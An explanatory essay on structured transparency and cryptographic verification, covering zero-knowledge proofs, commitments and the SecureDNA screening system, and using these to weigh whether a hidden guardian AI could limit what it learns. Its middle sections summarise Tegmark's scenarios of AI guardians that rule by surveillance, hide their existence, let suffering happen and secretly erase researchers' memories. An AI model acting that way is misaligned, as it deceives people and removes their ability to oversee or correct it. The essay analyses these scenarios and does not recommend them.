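# Structured transparency, cryptographic verification and the cooperation of the watched

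## The argument about open and hidden guardians

Structured transparency means arranging a flow of information so that certain parties learn certain facts, for certain uses, and nothing more. Eric Drexler suggested the name, and Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) gave the idea a general form with five components in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. The practice is much older. A secret ballot gives the public the count but keeps each vote private. A bomb-sniffing dog signals whether a bag holds explosives without revealing anything else about its contents, whereas an officer who opens the bag sees everything in it.

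Cryptography, the study of techniques for encoding, protecting and authenticating data, has widened the range of such checks. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Secure multiparty computation lets several organisations compute a joint result without sharing their records. A secure enclave is a region of a chip meant to protect data even from the machine's owner. In *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, Garfinkel (2021) suggests that computing on data nobody can read might one day allow surveillance that detects signs of crime without revealing the rest of people's lives. He treats this as a distant prospect because it requires so much computation and no classifier is yet accurate enough for rare crimes such as terrorism.

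Some writers on the long-run future of AI have imagined a guardian, a superintelligent AI that would watch over humanity to prevent catastrophes such as a nuclear war or the creation of a hostile rival AI. It would be a far more powerful watcher than a police force and could presumably see nearly everything. It is less clear whether it would need to, and one argument holds that this depends on whether people know the guardian exists.

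### The dictator and the protector god

The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve ways the world might go in the age of advanced AI. Two of them feature benevolent guardians, one open and one hidden.

One is the "benevolent dictator", which Conn (2017) describes in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a summary of the book for the Future of Life Institute: "Everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules". Everyone wears a security bracelet or an implant that can watch, punish, sedate or kill them. Some rules vary by region, while others apply everywhere, including bans on harming people, making weapons and trying to build a rival superintelligence. Most people approve of this, and those who want more say in their own future keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal.

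The other is the "protector god", which in Conn's summary "hides well enough that many humans even doubt the AI's existence". It monitors all human activity closely and acts through nudges too small to notice. If it had existed in the 1930s, Tegmark suggests, it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke, and it could avert an accidental nuclear war through an event that people would attribute to luck. In his account, the protector god lets some preventable suffering happen to stay hidden. He compares it to the British codebreakers in the film *The Imitation Game*, who acted on only a fraction of their warnings about submarine attacks. It may also hold back human technology so that nobody becomes able to detect it.

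Both guardians watch everyone, the dictator through the bracelet and the protector god without it, and neither uses anything like a narrow check. A citizen who cared only about privacy would have little reason to prefer one to the other. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had earlier proposed an "AI Nanny" to keep the planet under control while people work out how to bring about a good Singularity, meaning the runaway growth of machine intelligence. Tegmark likens the protector god to the AI Nanny, except that the protector god hides. The AI Nanny would also watch broadly. The abstract of Goertzel's paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* describes it as having "mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers", and *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, lists a global surveillance network among its components.

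Another of Tegmark's scenarios, the "gatekeeper", does involve restraint. The gatekeeper's only goal is to prevent a second superintelligence while interfering as little as possible, and it uses the least intrusive surveillance technology that will do the job. But it also works largely out of sight. If discouragement failed, it might sabotage researchers by quietly erasing their memories of their progress. Tegmark thus combines limited surveillance with near-invisibility, and he doesn't specify how the surveillance would work. If the argument for openness is right, this combination is much harder to achieve than it sounds.

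### The argument in steps

Suppose a guardian wants to know whether a company that makes DNA to order has produced any sequence from a list of dangerous viruses. The guardian could read all the company's files. Or the company could run an agreed test on its own files and prove that it has produced none of those sequences. The guardian would then learn only that fact, and everything else about the customers' orders would stay private. The second method needs the company's help, and the argument generalises from cases like this one.

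1. Methods that let a watcher check one narrow claim, without seeing everything behind it, work only if the watched party does its part.
2. The watched party does its part only if it knows of the check and agrees to it.
3. A hidden guardian cannot ask for that agreement without revealing itself.
4. A hidden guardian therefore cannot use these methods, and has to find out what it needs by watching broadly.
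5. An open guardian can ask. So only an open guardian can replace broad watching with narrow checks.

The premises are different kinds of claim, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the others. The claim that the methods need the watched party's cooperation is technical, and could be true of some methods and false of others. The claim that people help only when they know and agree is about motives and institutions. The premise about asking assumes that a request has to come in the guardian's own name.

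The conclusion is also weaker than it may look, because it concerns only what an open guardian *can* do. Tegmark's dictator is as open as a ruler could be and still puts a bracelet on everyone. Someone who wants narrow checks therefore needs a further reason to think that an open guardian would choose them, or that somebody could limit it to them.

The fourth step is also ambiguous. It could mean that a hidden guardian cannot limit what it learns (the strong reading), or only that it cannot show anyone that it does so (the weak reading). The two readings call for different evidence, and an example from Garfinkel helps to separate them. He notes that agencies such as the US National Security Agency, to varying degrees, collect and store readable data but restrict what each analyst may look up. If the restrictions work, the analysts learn less, but people outside the agency have weaker assurance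 of this than cryptography could give them, because the restrictions depend on the agency's continued self-restraint.

The example also shows that "learn" is ambiguous. An agency that stores a million messages and opens ten has collected far more than it has read. For a guardian, the distinction might be between what its sensors record and what its decision-making part can use. Anyone who defends or attacks the strong claim has to say which of these counts as learning.

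If the strong claim is true, life under a hidden guardian means a real loss of privacy, whatever the guardian's intentions. If only the weak claim is true, people under a hidden guardian might keep nearly all their privacy but have no grounds for relying on it, which would still be a serious defect. Trask and colleagues point to the old question of who watches the watchers, because each overseer that society appoints is another well-informed party that might misuse what it knows. Nobody is in a position to ask that question about a hidden guardian.

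### Who has to cooperate, and how far

These checks involve up to four parties. The guardian wants to learn a fact. The watched party is the person, firm or state that the fact is about. A custodian is a third party, such as a telephone company, that holds records about the watched party. The public has an interest in whether the guardian keeps to its limits.

Data custodians complicate the argument, because a person can be checked through them without taking part. In the surveillance scheme that Garfinkel sketches, technology companies keep their users' data and run a joint computation with a government agency, which receives only a list of people its classifier flags as suspicious. The scheme requires the companies to cooperate but requires nothing of their users.

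In cryptography, a prover shows that a claim is true and a verifier checks it. When a guardian inspects a laboratory, the laboratory is the prover and the guardian is the verifier. The guardian can also be the prover, if the public checks whether it has kept to its rules.

"Cooperation" is equally ambiguous, since it can mean anything from awareness to free consent. It is useful to distinguish three grades of cooperation, all of which occur in everyday life.

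- **Knowing that a check exists.** A traveller sees a sniffer dog working its way along the luggage belt. She knows about the check and contributes nothing to it. (The dog would do just as well with the bag of someone who had not noticed it.)
- **Taking part.** A firm under a tax audit has to open its books and answer questions. The auditor cannot do the job without those records, but the firm may resent every minute and hand them over only because the law compels it.
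- **Consenting freely.** A customer shows a driving licence at the door of a bar to prove her age. She could put it away and go home instead.

The second step of the argument requires both knowledge and agreement, but the audit shows that a party can participate without agreeing. A guardian with a dictator's powers could presumably compel a great deal of participation. Whether compelled participation is enough depends on the tool and on whether the watched party can take part dishonestly.

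People sometimes summarize the requirement by saying that the tools need "a known, consenting verifier". This phrase combines two conditions, that the prover knows the verifier and that the prover is willing, since the consent that matters comes from the party with something to reveal. Either condition can hold without the other. The audited firm knows its verifier but is unwilling, while a company that publishes its accounts is willing but does not know who reads them. Zero-knowledge proofs also differ in whether they involve a particular verifier. In the interactive kind, as Garfinkel explains, prover and verifier exchange messages, and the exchange convinces only that verifier. In the non-interactive kind, the prover publishes a proof once and anyone may check it.

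The argument holds only if a hidden guardian is not a known verifier and has no willing provers. The first condition is true by definition, but the second does not follow from it.

### Keys, signatures, hashes and commitments

The watched party's contribution can be small, often a calculation that only the holder of a secret can do. A few standard techniques make this possible, and most of the more elaborate tools build on them.

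A *key* is a piece of information that controls a code. In older codes the sender and the receiver shared a single key, which meant that they first had to find a safe way of agreeing on one. Public-key encryption, a product of the 1970s, gives each person a pair. Anyone may know the public key and use it to scramble a message, but only the matching private key will unscramble it. Write *u* for the public key, *r* for the private key and *m* for the message. With Enc as the scrambling rule and Dec as the unscrambling rule, the system has to satisfy

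Dec(Enc(*m*, *u*), *r*) = *m*,

and there must be no practical way to get from Enc(*m*, *u*) back to *m* without *r*.

A *digital signature* uses such a pair to show where a message came from. The owner feeds the message and the private key into a signing rule, which produces a code. Anyone with the public key can test that code against the message, and the test fails if even one letter has been altered. Web browsers use signatures to confirm that a shopper has reached the real shop. Signatures could also improve on the driving licence, which Trask and colleagues use as an example of oversharing. A customer who only needs to prove her age has to show the door staff everything printed on the card, because a date of birth cut out of it would convince nobody. An authority could instead sign a statement saying only that the owner of a certain public key is over eighteen. The customer would prove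 that the key was hers by signing a fresh message at the door, without revealing her name or address. The authority's signature would show that it vouched for the statement, but would not be evidence that the statement is true.

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, called the hash. The same data always give the same hash, and a tiny change in the data gives a completely different one. It is impractical to work backwards from a hash to data that would produce it, or to find two different pieces of data with the same hash. Garfinkel compares hashes to fingerprints, which identify a person without revealing anything else about them.

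A *commitment* is a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. People usually compare it to a locked box that one person hands to another while keeping the key. The recipient cannot look inside, and the sender can no longer change the contents. A hash can serve as a simple commitment. A scientist who is not ready to publish a result can print its hash in a newspaper, and when the result comes out, readers can hash it and confirm that she had it on that date. WikiLeaks has posted hashes of documents before releasing them, and in at least one case the released documents did not match the hashes.

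A bare hash is a poor commitment to a secret that people can guess. If the secret is "yes" or "no", a curious reader simply hashes both words and compares. The remedy is to mix in a long random number *k* and publish

*c* = H(*x*, *k*),

where H is the hash function and *x* is the secret. To open the commitment, its maker reveals *x* and *k*. Until then *c* hides *x*, because nobody can guess *k*, and it binds the maker, who cannot find a different pair that gives the same *c*.

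One commitment can also cover a whole archive. In a method Ralph Merkle proposed in the late 1970s, a firm hashes every record, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. Publishing this top hash commits the firm to all the records. To show later that a record belonged to the archive, the firm reveals the record and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, or about twenty hashes for a million records. An inspector can then confirm that the firm has not rewritten the record since the commitment, while learning almost nothing about the others. The proof does not show whether the record was accurate when the firm first wrote it down.

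All of these devices restrict who can produce evidence but not who can check it. Anyone can check a signature or an opened commitment, including a party whose existence nobody suspects, but only the holder of the private key can sign, and only someone who already has the records can commit to them or open one for inspection. A guardian that secretly copied the firm's archive could compute every hash in the tree, but it would already have all the records.

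## Structured transparency and its five components

A signature or a commitment performs one narrow function, and a real check has to combine several such tools. Trask and colleagues, who built a framework around Drexler's phrase "structured transparency", start from the whole flow of information. They define a system as having structured transparency to the extent that it enforces a flow somebody chose beforehand.

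The definition doesn't settle which information flows are good. Trask and colleagues cite Helen Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity", which holds that people care less about restricting information than about whether it flows in a way that suits the setting. A patient, for example, tells her doctor things she would not want her employer to hear. Trask and colleagues then set aside which flows to aim for and discuss how to achieve them. This gap matters for a guardian, because whoever writes the standard can make it as loose as they like. If the rule allows the AI to know everything about everyone, Tegmark's dictator and its bracelets satisfy it perfectly.

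A guardian's task also belongs to the hardest class of flow they describe. A message is fairly easy to protect while it is passed on, since an envelope will do. It is harder to protect data that an outsider has to process for its owner, as a doctor or a film-recommendation service does. The hardest case is when the party that combines the data also wants to learn something from it, such as an average or the identity of one person in a million.

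### Why one fact brings others with it

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether the company that makes DNA to order has screened every order against an agreed list of hazards, and the company simply hands over its order book.

The inspector now has a copy that she could pass to a competitor, although the law might punish her afterwards. Trask and colleagues call this the copy problem. She has also learned what every customer is working on, when she needed only one fact about the orders as a whole. This is the bundling problem, and it is hard to solve because the surrounding detail often makes a fact believable. Surveillance footage that places a suspect at a scene also shows everyone else who was there, but a single frame cropped to the suspect's face would prove little.

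In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) added an edit problem, which is that the company might have deleted an order before handing over the book and the inspector couldn't tell. Society usually handles all these problems with a trusted overseer, which brings back the question of who oversees the overseer. In the framework, this is the recursive oversight problem.

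Trask and colleagues think that digital tools can deal well with bundling and oversight, but that nothing will ever fully solve the copy problem. An inspection is therefore safest if the inspector never receives the order book.

### One order book, five guarantees

The framework has five components, and the company needs all of them to convince the inspector while keeping its customers' orders private.

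*Input privacy* means that someone can process information without being able to read it, as the post office carries a letter in its envelope. The company could achieve this easily by screening the orders on its own computers and letting nothing out. But it would then need a readable copy of the hazard list, which the keeper of the list may not want to hand over. If neither side will show its data, they can use encrypted computation. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on scrambled data, but takes a lot of computing even for simple tasks. Secure multiparty computation needs less computing but many more messages between the participants. A secure enclave is another option for those willing to trust the chip. The company has to act in every version, because it holds the orders in readable form and has to encrypt them, split them up or load them into the enclave. An inspector who had quietly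 taken a readable copy could encrypt it later, but she would already have been able to read the orders.

The answer can leak too. *Output privacy* means that the person who receives a result cannot work backwards from it to the data. Suppose the inspector slips one biotech firm's unpublished gene into the hazard list. A single "yes" would then tell her that the company has sold it. The best-known tool here is differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures. Let *A* be the noisy procedure, and let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of data that differ in one record. The procedure is differentially private, with strength ε, if for every such pair and every possible answer *y*

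Pr[*A*(*D*) = *y*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*D*′) = *y*].

When ε is 0.1, adding or removing any one order can change the probability of any given answer by at most about a tenth. Whoever computes the answer has to add the noise, and the customers don't have to do anything.

Adding noise works well for statistics, but it works poorly for a guardian who wants to know whether one order in a million was for a dangerous virus, because the noise is meant to hide the effect of any single order. For rare threats, output privacy has to come from narrowing the question instead, with a fixed list and a limit on how often anyone may ask. The company, or whoever else runs the computation, then has to refuse questions outside those limits.

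*Input verification* concerns where the hidden data came from, like the signature on a letter. Customers can sign their orders, and the company can publish a commitment to the day's order book so that it can't substitute harmless orders later. A zero-knowledge proof can then refer to the committed book without revealing its contents. *Structured Transparency Continued*, a lesson from OpenMined, which develops such tools, illustrates the limits of signatures with a researcher choosing among 635 owners of breast-cancer data that she isn't allowed to see. If forty are well-known hospitals, she can learn a good deal from their signatures. A signature from one of the other 595 shows only that she is dealing with the same stranger each time, so somebody has to try the data and vouch for it.

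A commitment fixes the orders in the DNA company's book, but it doesn't prove that the book contains every order, since the company may have left one out. Customers could check that their own orders appear in the committed book, just as each voter in a verifiable election can check that the count included her vote. An honest customer might notice an omission, but a customer who had secretly ordered a virus would have no reason to complain, so nobody would report the omission that matters most. To close the gap, someone outside the transaction has to provide evidence, perhaps the manufacturer of the synthesis machine, through a tamper-resistant counter inside it.

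*Output verification* lets the inspector confirm that the company ran the agreed program against the agreed list and didn't just type "no matches". Trask and colleagues compare it to the wax seal on the letter. A tax auditor traditionally gets this assurance by going through the accounts. With the newer tools, the company can attach a proof that the agreed program, run on the committed orders, gave the stated result. The company has to produce the proof, and the inspector has to check that it refers to the right program. Much of the framework's political promise depends on output verification, because a small organisation could audit data that it has no access to, and society would not have to create another all-knowing overseer. Bluemke and colleagues describe an early project with a similar aim, in which Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand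 planned to let outside researchers audit recommendation algorithms without taking copies of them.

The last component, *flow governance*, settles who can change the other four. An inspector with the power to rewrite the hazard list could undo every protection described so far. OpenMined distinguishes control by a single keyholder, control by consensus, in which every keyholder has a veto, and threshold schemes, in which some agreed share of them is enough. Secret sharing makes the veto more than a promise. To divide a key *k* among three parties, a computer picks two random numbers *k*₁ and *k*₂ below some large number *p*, and chooses *k*₃ so that

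*k* = *k*₁ + *k*₂ + *k*₃ (mod *p*).

Recovering *k* takes all three shares, and any two reveal nothing about it. The company, a health ministry and an association of customers might each hold a share of the key that authorises a change to the list. All three have to take part, and the scheme fails if they collude.

### What SecureDNA hides, and from whom

A system close to this example already exists. The MIT Media Lab began the Secure DNA project in 2019, according to the 2026 review *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, and the SecureDNA Foundation launched the working system in late 2022. It is free to use. The cryptographers Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir co-wrote the paper that presents it, *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026). In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering,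 and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, an outside team (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed how the system works, partly from its source code.

The system breaks each order into short fragments and looks for them in a database of hazards. The shortest fragments it flags, according to the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins, are 30 base pairs long. Each base is one of four letters, so such a fragment carries only 60 bits of information. A plain hash would leave it open to guessing, so SecureDNA uses a hash that nobody can compute without the help of a secret key. For a fragment *s*, an ordinary hash function *M* and a key *k*, the keyed hash is

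*f*ₖ(*s*) = *M*(*s*)ᵏ,

in a kind of arithmetic where it is impractical to recover *k* from the result. The DNA firm has the fragment, a group of keyservers has the key, and neither should learn what the other has. In the standard form of the trick, they proceed as follows.

1. The firm picks a random number *r* and sends the keyservers *M*(*s*)ʳ, which looks like noise to them.
2. The keyservers raise this to the power *k* and return *M*(*s*)ʳᵏ. (Each keyserver holds only a share of *k*, and the firm combines their replies.)
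3. The firm cancels *r* by raising the result to the power 1/*r*, and now has *M*(*s*)ᵏ.
4. The firm sends this keyed hash to the database, which holds the keyed hashes of all the hazards and replies whether it is among them.

Because every search needs the keyservers, they can limit how many searches a firm makes. Without a limit, someone could discover the hazard list by trying one sequence after another.

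| Party | The order | The hazard list | The result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Sees it | Hidden | Sees it |
| DNA firm | Sees it | Hidden | Sees it |
| Keyservers | See blinded fragments and count them | Hidden | Hidden |
| Database operator | Sees keyed hashes and counts them | Sees keyed hashes | Sees it |
| Curator of the list | Hidden | Sees it | Hidden |

The privacy is incomplete. The keyservers and the database record how many sequences each firm submits and when, which reveals something about its business. A fragment gives the same keyed hash until the key changes, so whoever runs the database could also detect a repeat order. A laboratory with permission to order a listed sequence has to send its permit, which names the sequences it covers. Sherman and colleagues had the impression that the SecureDNA team cares more about hiding the orders than the list, partly because most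 known hazards are already public and partly because the team is anxious for firms to adopt the system.

SecureDNA only partly enables a firm to show that it has screened every order. Version 1.1.0 has an optional mode, "verifiable screening", in which the database returns a signed record that covers a hash of the query and the reply. The firm can keep this as evidence that it screened the order, but a collection of signed records doesn't show that there were no other orders. Sherman and colleagues list a dishonest firm's ability to make any sequence it likes among the system's inherent limitations. An inspector could compare the number of signed records with the number of shipments, but she would then be relying on the shipping records.

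Sherman and colleagues also found a more ordinary flaw. The firm's computer could verify the servers' identity, but the servers couldn't verify which firm they were dealing with. A corrupt server could have exploited this to get around the search limits. They rated the risk as low, and version 1.1.0 adopted their fix. The underlying cryptography was never broken, but its mathematical guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the system. The developers also told them that the main defence against abuse of the search function is monitoring software that isn't public.

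None of this protects the public unless firms use it. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, reports more than 700 known DNA providers, only a small fraction of which have screening that outsiders can identify. On 5 November 2026 the US government began to put pressure on providers through their customers, announcing that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA from approved providers, which have to verify customers' identities and screen their orders. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report, 王 (2026) quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days and cover only sequences of 50 base pairs or more, a limit that Kevin Esvelt, one of SecureDNA's developers, criticised. They do not cover privately funded buyers,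 a gap that NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close.

Screening requires the company's participation but not its free consent, because a provider that wants to keep its federally funded customers will screen even if it dislikes the idea. The customers only place an order, and the cryptography would work just as well if they had never heard of it.

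### The dog and its audience

The case for taking such tools seriously in surveillance goes back at least to a talk Garfinkel gave at a 2018 effective altruism conference. He argued that technology could soften two trade-offs that people usually assume, though he thought it implausible to deny them altogether. The first is that more privacy means less security, because an officer who leaves a bag closed doesn't find the bomb in it. The second is that more accountability means less security, because a government that publishes its methods helps people evade them. His main example was the sniffer dog.

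The privacy protection in the example depends on the dog's accuracy. If a dog barked at one in every thousand harmless bags, officers at an airport that handles a million bags would open about a thousand of them unnecessarily.

The other half concerns accountability. The owner of the bag can see that a dog is sniffing it and that nobody is rummaging through it. She can also hear whether the dog barks, so an officer would have trouble falsely claiming that it had barked.

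Garfinkel expected software to take over the dog's role. A program could read the data and pass on only the suspicious cases, or blur faces in police video before anyone watched it. He thought programs would be easier to supervise than people, because one audit of a program covers every case it handles, and its error rate, unlike that of an officer's hunches, can be measured. Programs are also less prone to some human abuses. Staff at the National Security Agency had looked up their partners and former partners often enough to have a word for it, "LoveInt". Some searches might not require anyone to collect the data. Garfinkel cited a protocol, which he believed Estonia had used, that finds mismatches between companies' tax records without showing the records to the state.

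If the dog in the example works at night in a locked baggage hall, it protects the contents of the suitcases just as well as when their owners are present, but the owners cannot tell whether a dog went past or an officer opened everything. Secrecy therefore removes accountability without reducing privacy. For a hidden guardian, this favours the weak reading of the argument (it cannot show anyone that it limits what it learns) over the strong one (it cannot limit what it learns), at least for tools that resemble dogs.

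### Drexler's sealed system

Drexler's later essay *Security without Dystopia* extends the example of the dog to a whole society. He imagines AI systems working inside a secure boundary with access to rich sources of information. They may follow any clue, but they can report only specific identifiers of a threat, such as signs of a planned hijacking or a biological attack. Human investigators outside the boundary can question the system, within a "query budget" and only about the case at hand. Strong evidence of a serious threat lets them learn more, much as a court might grant a subpoena. Several keyholders must agree to any sensitive action, and they can withdraw permissions that are abused.

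The sketch limits what leaves the sealed system but not what enters it, so the AI reads everything. Of the five components, the design gives people output privacy and flow governance against the investigators, but no input privacy against the AI. This may be acceptable if the AI is only an instrument, just as people accept a sniffer dog smelling everything in a bag. But people might worry about what a superintelligent guardian knows. A guardian inside the boundary would learn everything, while one outside it, with a simpler AI doing the reading, would learn only the findings, provided that it can't open the boundary whenever it chooses.

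The sketch is awkward for the argument about openness because it requires so little of the people being watched, who sign nothing and prove nothing. The operators of the data sources have to let the data in, and the keyholders have to do their job, but the narrow result doesn't depend on anyone else. If this counts as checking a narrow claim "without seeing everything behind it", then the argument's first premise, that such methods work only if the watched party does its part, is false as it stands. A defender of the premise would reply that something did see everything behind the claim, and that a single failure could turn a store of readable data into ordinary mass surveillance. That reply seems right to me about the copy problem, but it shifts the question from what the watcher learns to what the watcher could learn.

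Drexler names complexity, reliability and trust as the unsolved problems, and notes that a bigger system has more ways to fail. He also suggests that openness about how such a system works would help parties who distrust one another to rely on it.

### Good tools for bad ends

Trask and colleagues call the tools of structured transparency "morally agnostic" and acknowledge that using them doesn't make an information flow good. Somebody could train an algorithm on people's online activity with flawless encryption and differential privacy, then use the results to manipulate them. This would harm people even though no individual's data leaked. Trask and colleagues recommend asking for whom a supposedly ideal flow is ideal.

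SecureDNA shows how similar the two uses can be. Its design hides the hazard list from the firms that search it, because the list might help an attacker. But this also prevents the firms from knowing what they are helping to look for. If a government replaced the viruses with passages from banned books, and the DNA orders with private messages, the same four steps would pick out the readers of those books, and the companies running the search would see only keyed hashes. The encryption works the same way with either list, so the protection has to come from flow governance, meaning the people who decide what goes on the list and whoever can check them.

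## Zero-knowledge proofs and what the prover must do

The DNA company has to convince an inspector that the agreed program found no matches in its committed order book, without showing her any orders. It isn't obvious that such a proof can exist, because proofs usually reveal more than their conclusions. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gives the example of Hamiltonian graphs, which are networks that allow a round trip through every point exactly once. The obvious way to prove that a network allows such a trip is to show one, but this also reveals the route. The paper defines zero-knowledge proofs as those that convey nothing except that the statement is true.

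### Completeness, soundness and the simulator

A zero-knowledge proof needs three properties. *Completeness* means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts. *Soundness* means that if the statement is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it, except with small probability. *Zero knowledge* means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true, even if she departs from the protocol to try to learn more.

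The method therefore leaves some chance of error. In a 1985 extended abstract, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff suggested an error rate of 1/2ⁿ for a statement *n* bits long, which is about one in a trillion when *n* is forty. The verifier also has to "actively ask questions" rather than just follow the proof, as a textbook reader does.

Learning nothing is harder to define. Suppose a man claims that he can tell two brands of cola apart. Out of his sight, his friend tosses a coin to choose a brand, then brings him a cup, and he names the brand. After twenty correct answers she believes him, since someone guessing would get all twenty right only about once in a million tries. But she already knew which brand was in each cup, so she could have written out the whole list of cups and correct answers without him.

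Cryptographers turn this observation into a definition by requiring a *simulator*, a program that doesn't have the prover's secret but can quickly write conversations that nobody can distinguish from real ones. If a simulator exists, the verifier could have run it instead of talking to the prover, so she gained nothing from the real conversation except confidence in the claim. The full definition requires a simulator for every strategy the verifier might follow, including dishonest ones.

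### Schnorr's protocol with small numbers

Claus Schnorr's protocol, from 1989, proves that somebody knows the private key that belongs to a public key. It uses arithmetic in which only remainders count. With remainders after division by *p* = 23, the powers of *g* = 2 are

2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1,

and then the list repeats. It has eleven entries, so exponents matter only up to multiples of 11. Let the prover's secret be *x* = 7. The public key is the seventh entry, *y* = 2⁷ = 13.

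1. The prover picks a random number *r* = 5, keeps it secret and sends *t* = 2⁵ = 9.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge between 0 and 10, say *c* = 3, and sends it.
3. The prover replies with *s* = *r* + *cx* = 5 + 21 = 26, which leaves 4 after division by 11.
4. The verifier checks that *g*ˢ = *t* · *y*ᶜ. On the left, 2⁴ = 16. On the right, 13³ leaves 12, and 9 · 12 = 108 leaves 16.

An honest prover always passes, because *g*ˢ = *g*ʳ⁺ᶜˣ = *g*ʳ · (*g*ˣ)ᶜ = *t* · *y*ᶜ. This is completeness.

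With numbers this small, anyone can find the secret by counting along the list to 13. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent built on elliptic curves, and nobody has published a practical way to find the secret in those systems on an ordinary computer.

To see why an impostor fails, suppose that a prover has sent *t* = 9 and could answer two different challenges, giving 4 in reply to challenge 3 and 6 in reply to challenge 8. Both answers pass the check:

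2⁴ = 9 · 13³ and 2⁶ = 9 · 13⁸.

Dividing the second equation by the first removes the 9 and leaves 2² = 13⁵. Since 13 is 2ˣ, 5*x* must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 11, and only *x* = 7 fits. Anyone who can answer two challenges can therefore work out the secret. Someone who can't work it out can be ready for at most one of the eleven challenges, and must hope the verifier picks it. An impostor would survive ten rounds about once in 26 billion attempts. Real systems draw the challenge from such a large range that a single round is enough.

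Besides knowing the secret key, an honest prover must take care not to reuse *r*, because anyone who sees both answers can extract the key by the same calculation.

### Writing the conversation backwards

A forger who can choose the challenge doesn't need the secret. She first picks *c* = 6 and *s* = 2, then looks for a *t* that satisfies 2² = *t* · 13⁶ modulo 23. Since 13⁶ leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 23, she needs a *t* for which 6*t* leaves 4. She can use *t* = 16, because 6 · 16 = 96, which is four more than a multiple of 23. The conversation "16, 6, 2" passes the check, although she never used the secret number 7.

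Her forgeries also have exactly the same distribution as honest conversations. An honest run produces one of 121 equally likely conversations, one for each combination of *c* and *s*. If the forger picks *c* and *s* at random, she produces the same 121 conversations with equal probability. She is therefore the simulator that the definition requires, at least when the verifier picks challenges at random.

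A dishonest verifier might instead choose the challenge after seeing *t*, hoping to learn something from the answer. The simulator then has to guess the challenge and start again whenever it guesses wrong. With eleven possible challenges this takes about eleven attempts, but with a realistic range the simulator would almost never guess right. A single full-size round of Schnorr's protocol therefore gives this guarantee only against an honest verifier. Designers can fix this by making the verifier commit to her challenge before she sees *t*.

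Anyone can fake such a conversation, but the verifier is convinced by hers because she received *t* before she sent her challenge and knows that nobody could have predicted the challenge. The written record doesn't prove that *t* came first or that the challenge was unpredictable.

### What an eavesdropper learns

Suppose a hidden guardian taps the line between the company and its inspector and records "9, 3, 4". These numbers pass the check, but so do the forger's. The guardian can't conclude anything from them unless it believes that the inspector chose 3 unpredictably after the 9 arrived, because she and the company could have agreed on the challenge beforehand. Similarly, someone watching a video of the cola tasting can't rule out that it was scripted. The guardian could rule out collusion if it had also watched the inspector choose her number and seen everything that passed between her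 and the company, but the narrow check was supposed to replace such broad watching.

The guardian also gets answers only to questions that other people ask. To get a proof of a new fact, it needs whoever holds the secret to run the protocol again.

The first premise of the argument about open and hidden guardians is nearly right for zero-knowledge proofs. Someone who holds the secret has to take part, though this may be a custodian, such as a bank, rather than the person the secret concerns. In an interactive proof, the prover knows that a check is taking place because they receive a challenge, but they may be wrong about who sent it.

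### From a key to an order book

Schnorr's protocol proves a different kind of statement from the one an inspector of DNA orders needs. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986) presented a method that begins with Hamiltonian networks, which have a tour that visits every point once and returns to the start. The prover redraws the network with its points shuffled and commits separately to each entry ("line" or "no line" for every pair of points). The verifier then tosses a coin. On heads, the prover opens every commitment and reveals the shuffle, so the verifier can check that the drawing shows the right network. On tails, the prover opens only the commitments along a tour, so the verifier sees that a tour exists but not the order in which it visits the original points. A prover who has no tour can prepare for heads or tails but not both, and would survive twenty rounds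 about once in a million attempts.

This matters because a computer can translate a great many other statements into statements about tours. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, showed that, if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. These are the statements for which some piece of evidence, called a witness, would let a computer confirm them quickly. "There is an order book that matches this commitment, and the screening program finds no hazard in it" is one of them, and its witness is the order book. (Modern systems encode the program more directly and don't go through tours.)

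Under the general result, the company does most of the work. It has to hold the order book in readable form and process all of it to produce the proof, which for a large computation takes far longer than running the program. The inspector may need only seconds to check the proof, but she can't tell from it whether the book is complete.

### Replacing the verifier with a hash

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to do without a live verifier, using a hash function in place of her random choice. The prover computes *t* as before and then sets

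*c* = H(*t*, *y*, *m*),

where *m* is any message or statement that the proof should cover. If the hash came out as 3 in the small example, the prover would answer *s* = 4 and publish *t* = 9 and *s* = 4. Anyone can recompute the hash and run the usual check, years later and without telling the prover. Schnorr's protocol becomes a digital signature on *m* in this way.

The hash forces the prover to choose *t* before learning the challenge *c*. A forger can still pick *c* = 6 and *s* = 2 and compute *t* = 16, but the hash of 16 must now be 6, which she can't control. She can try other numbers as often as she likes, though, with no verifier to notice her failures. With only eleven possible challenges, she would succeed after about eleven attempts.

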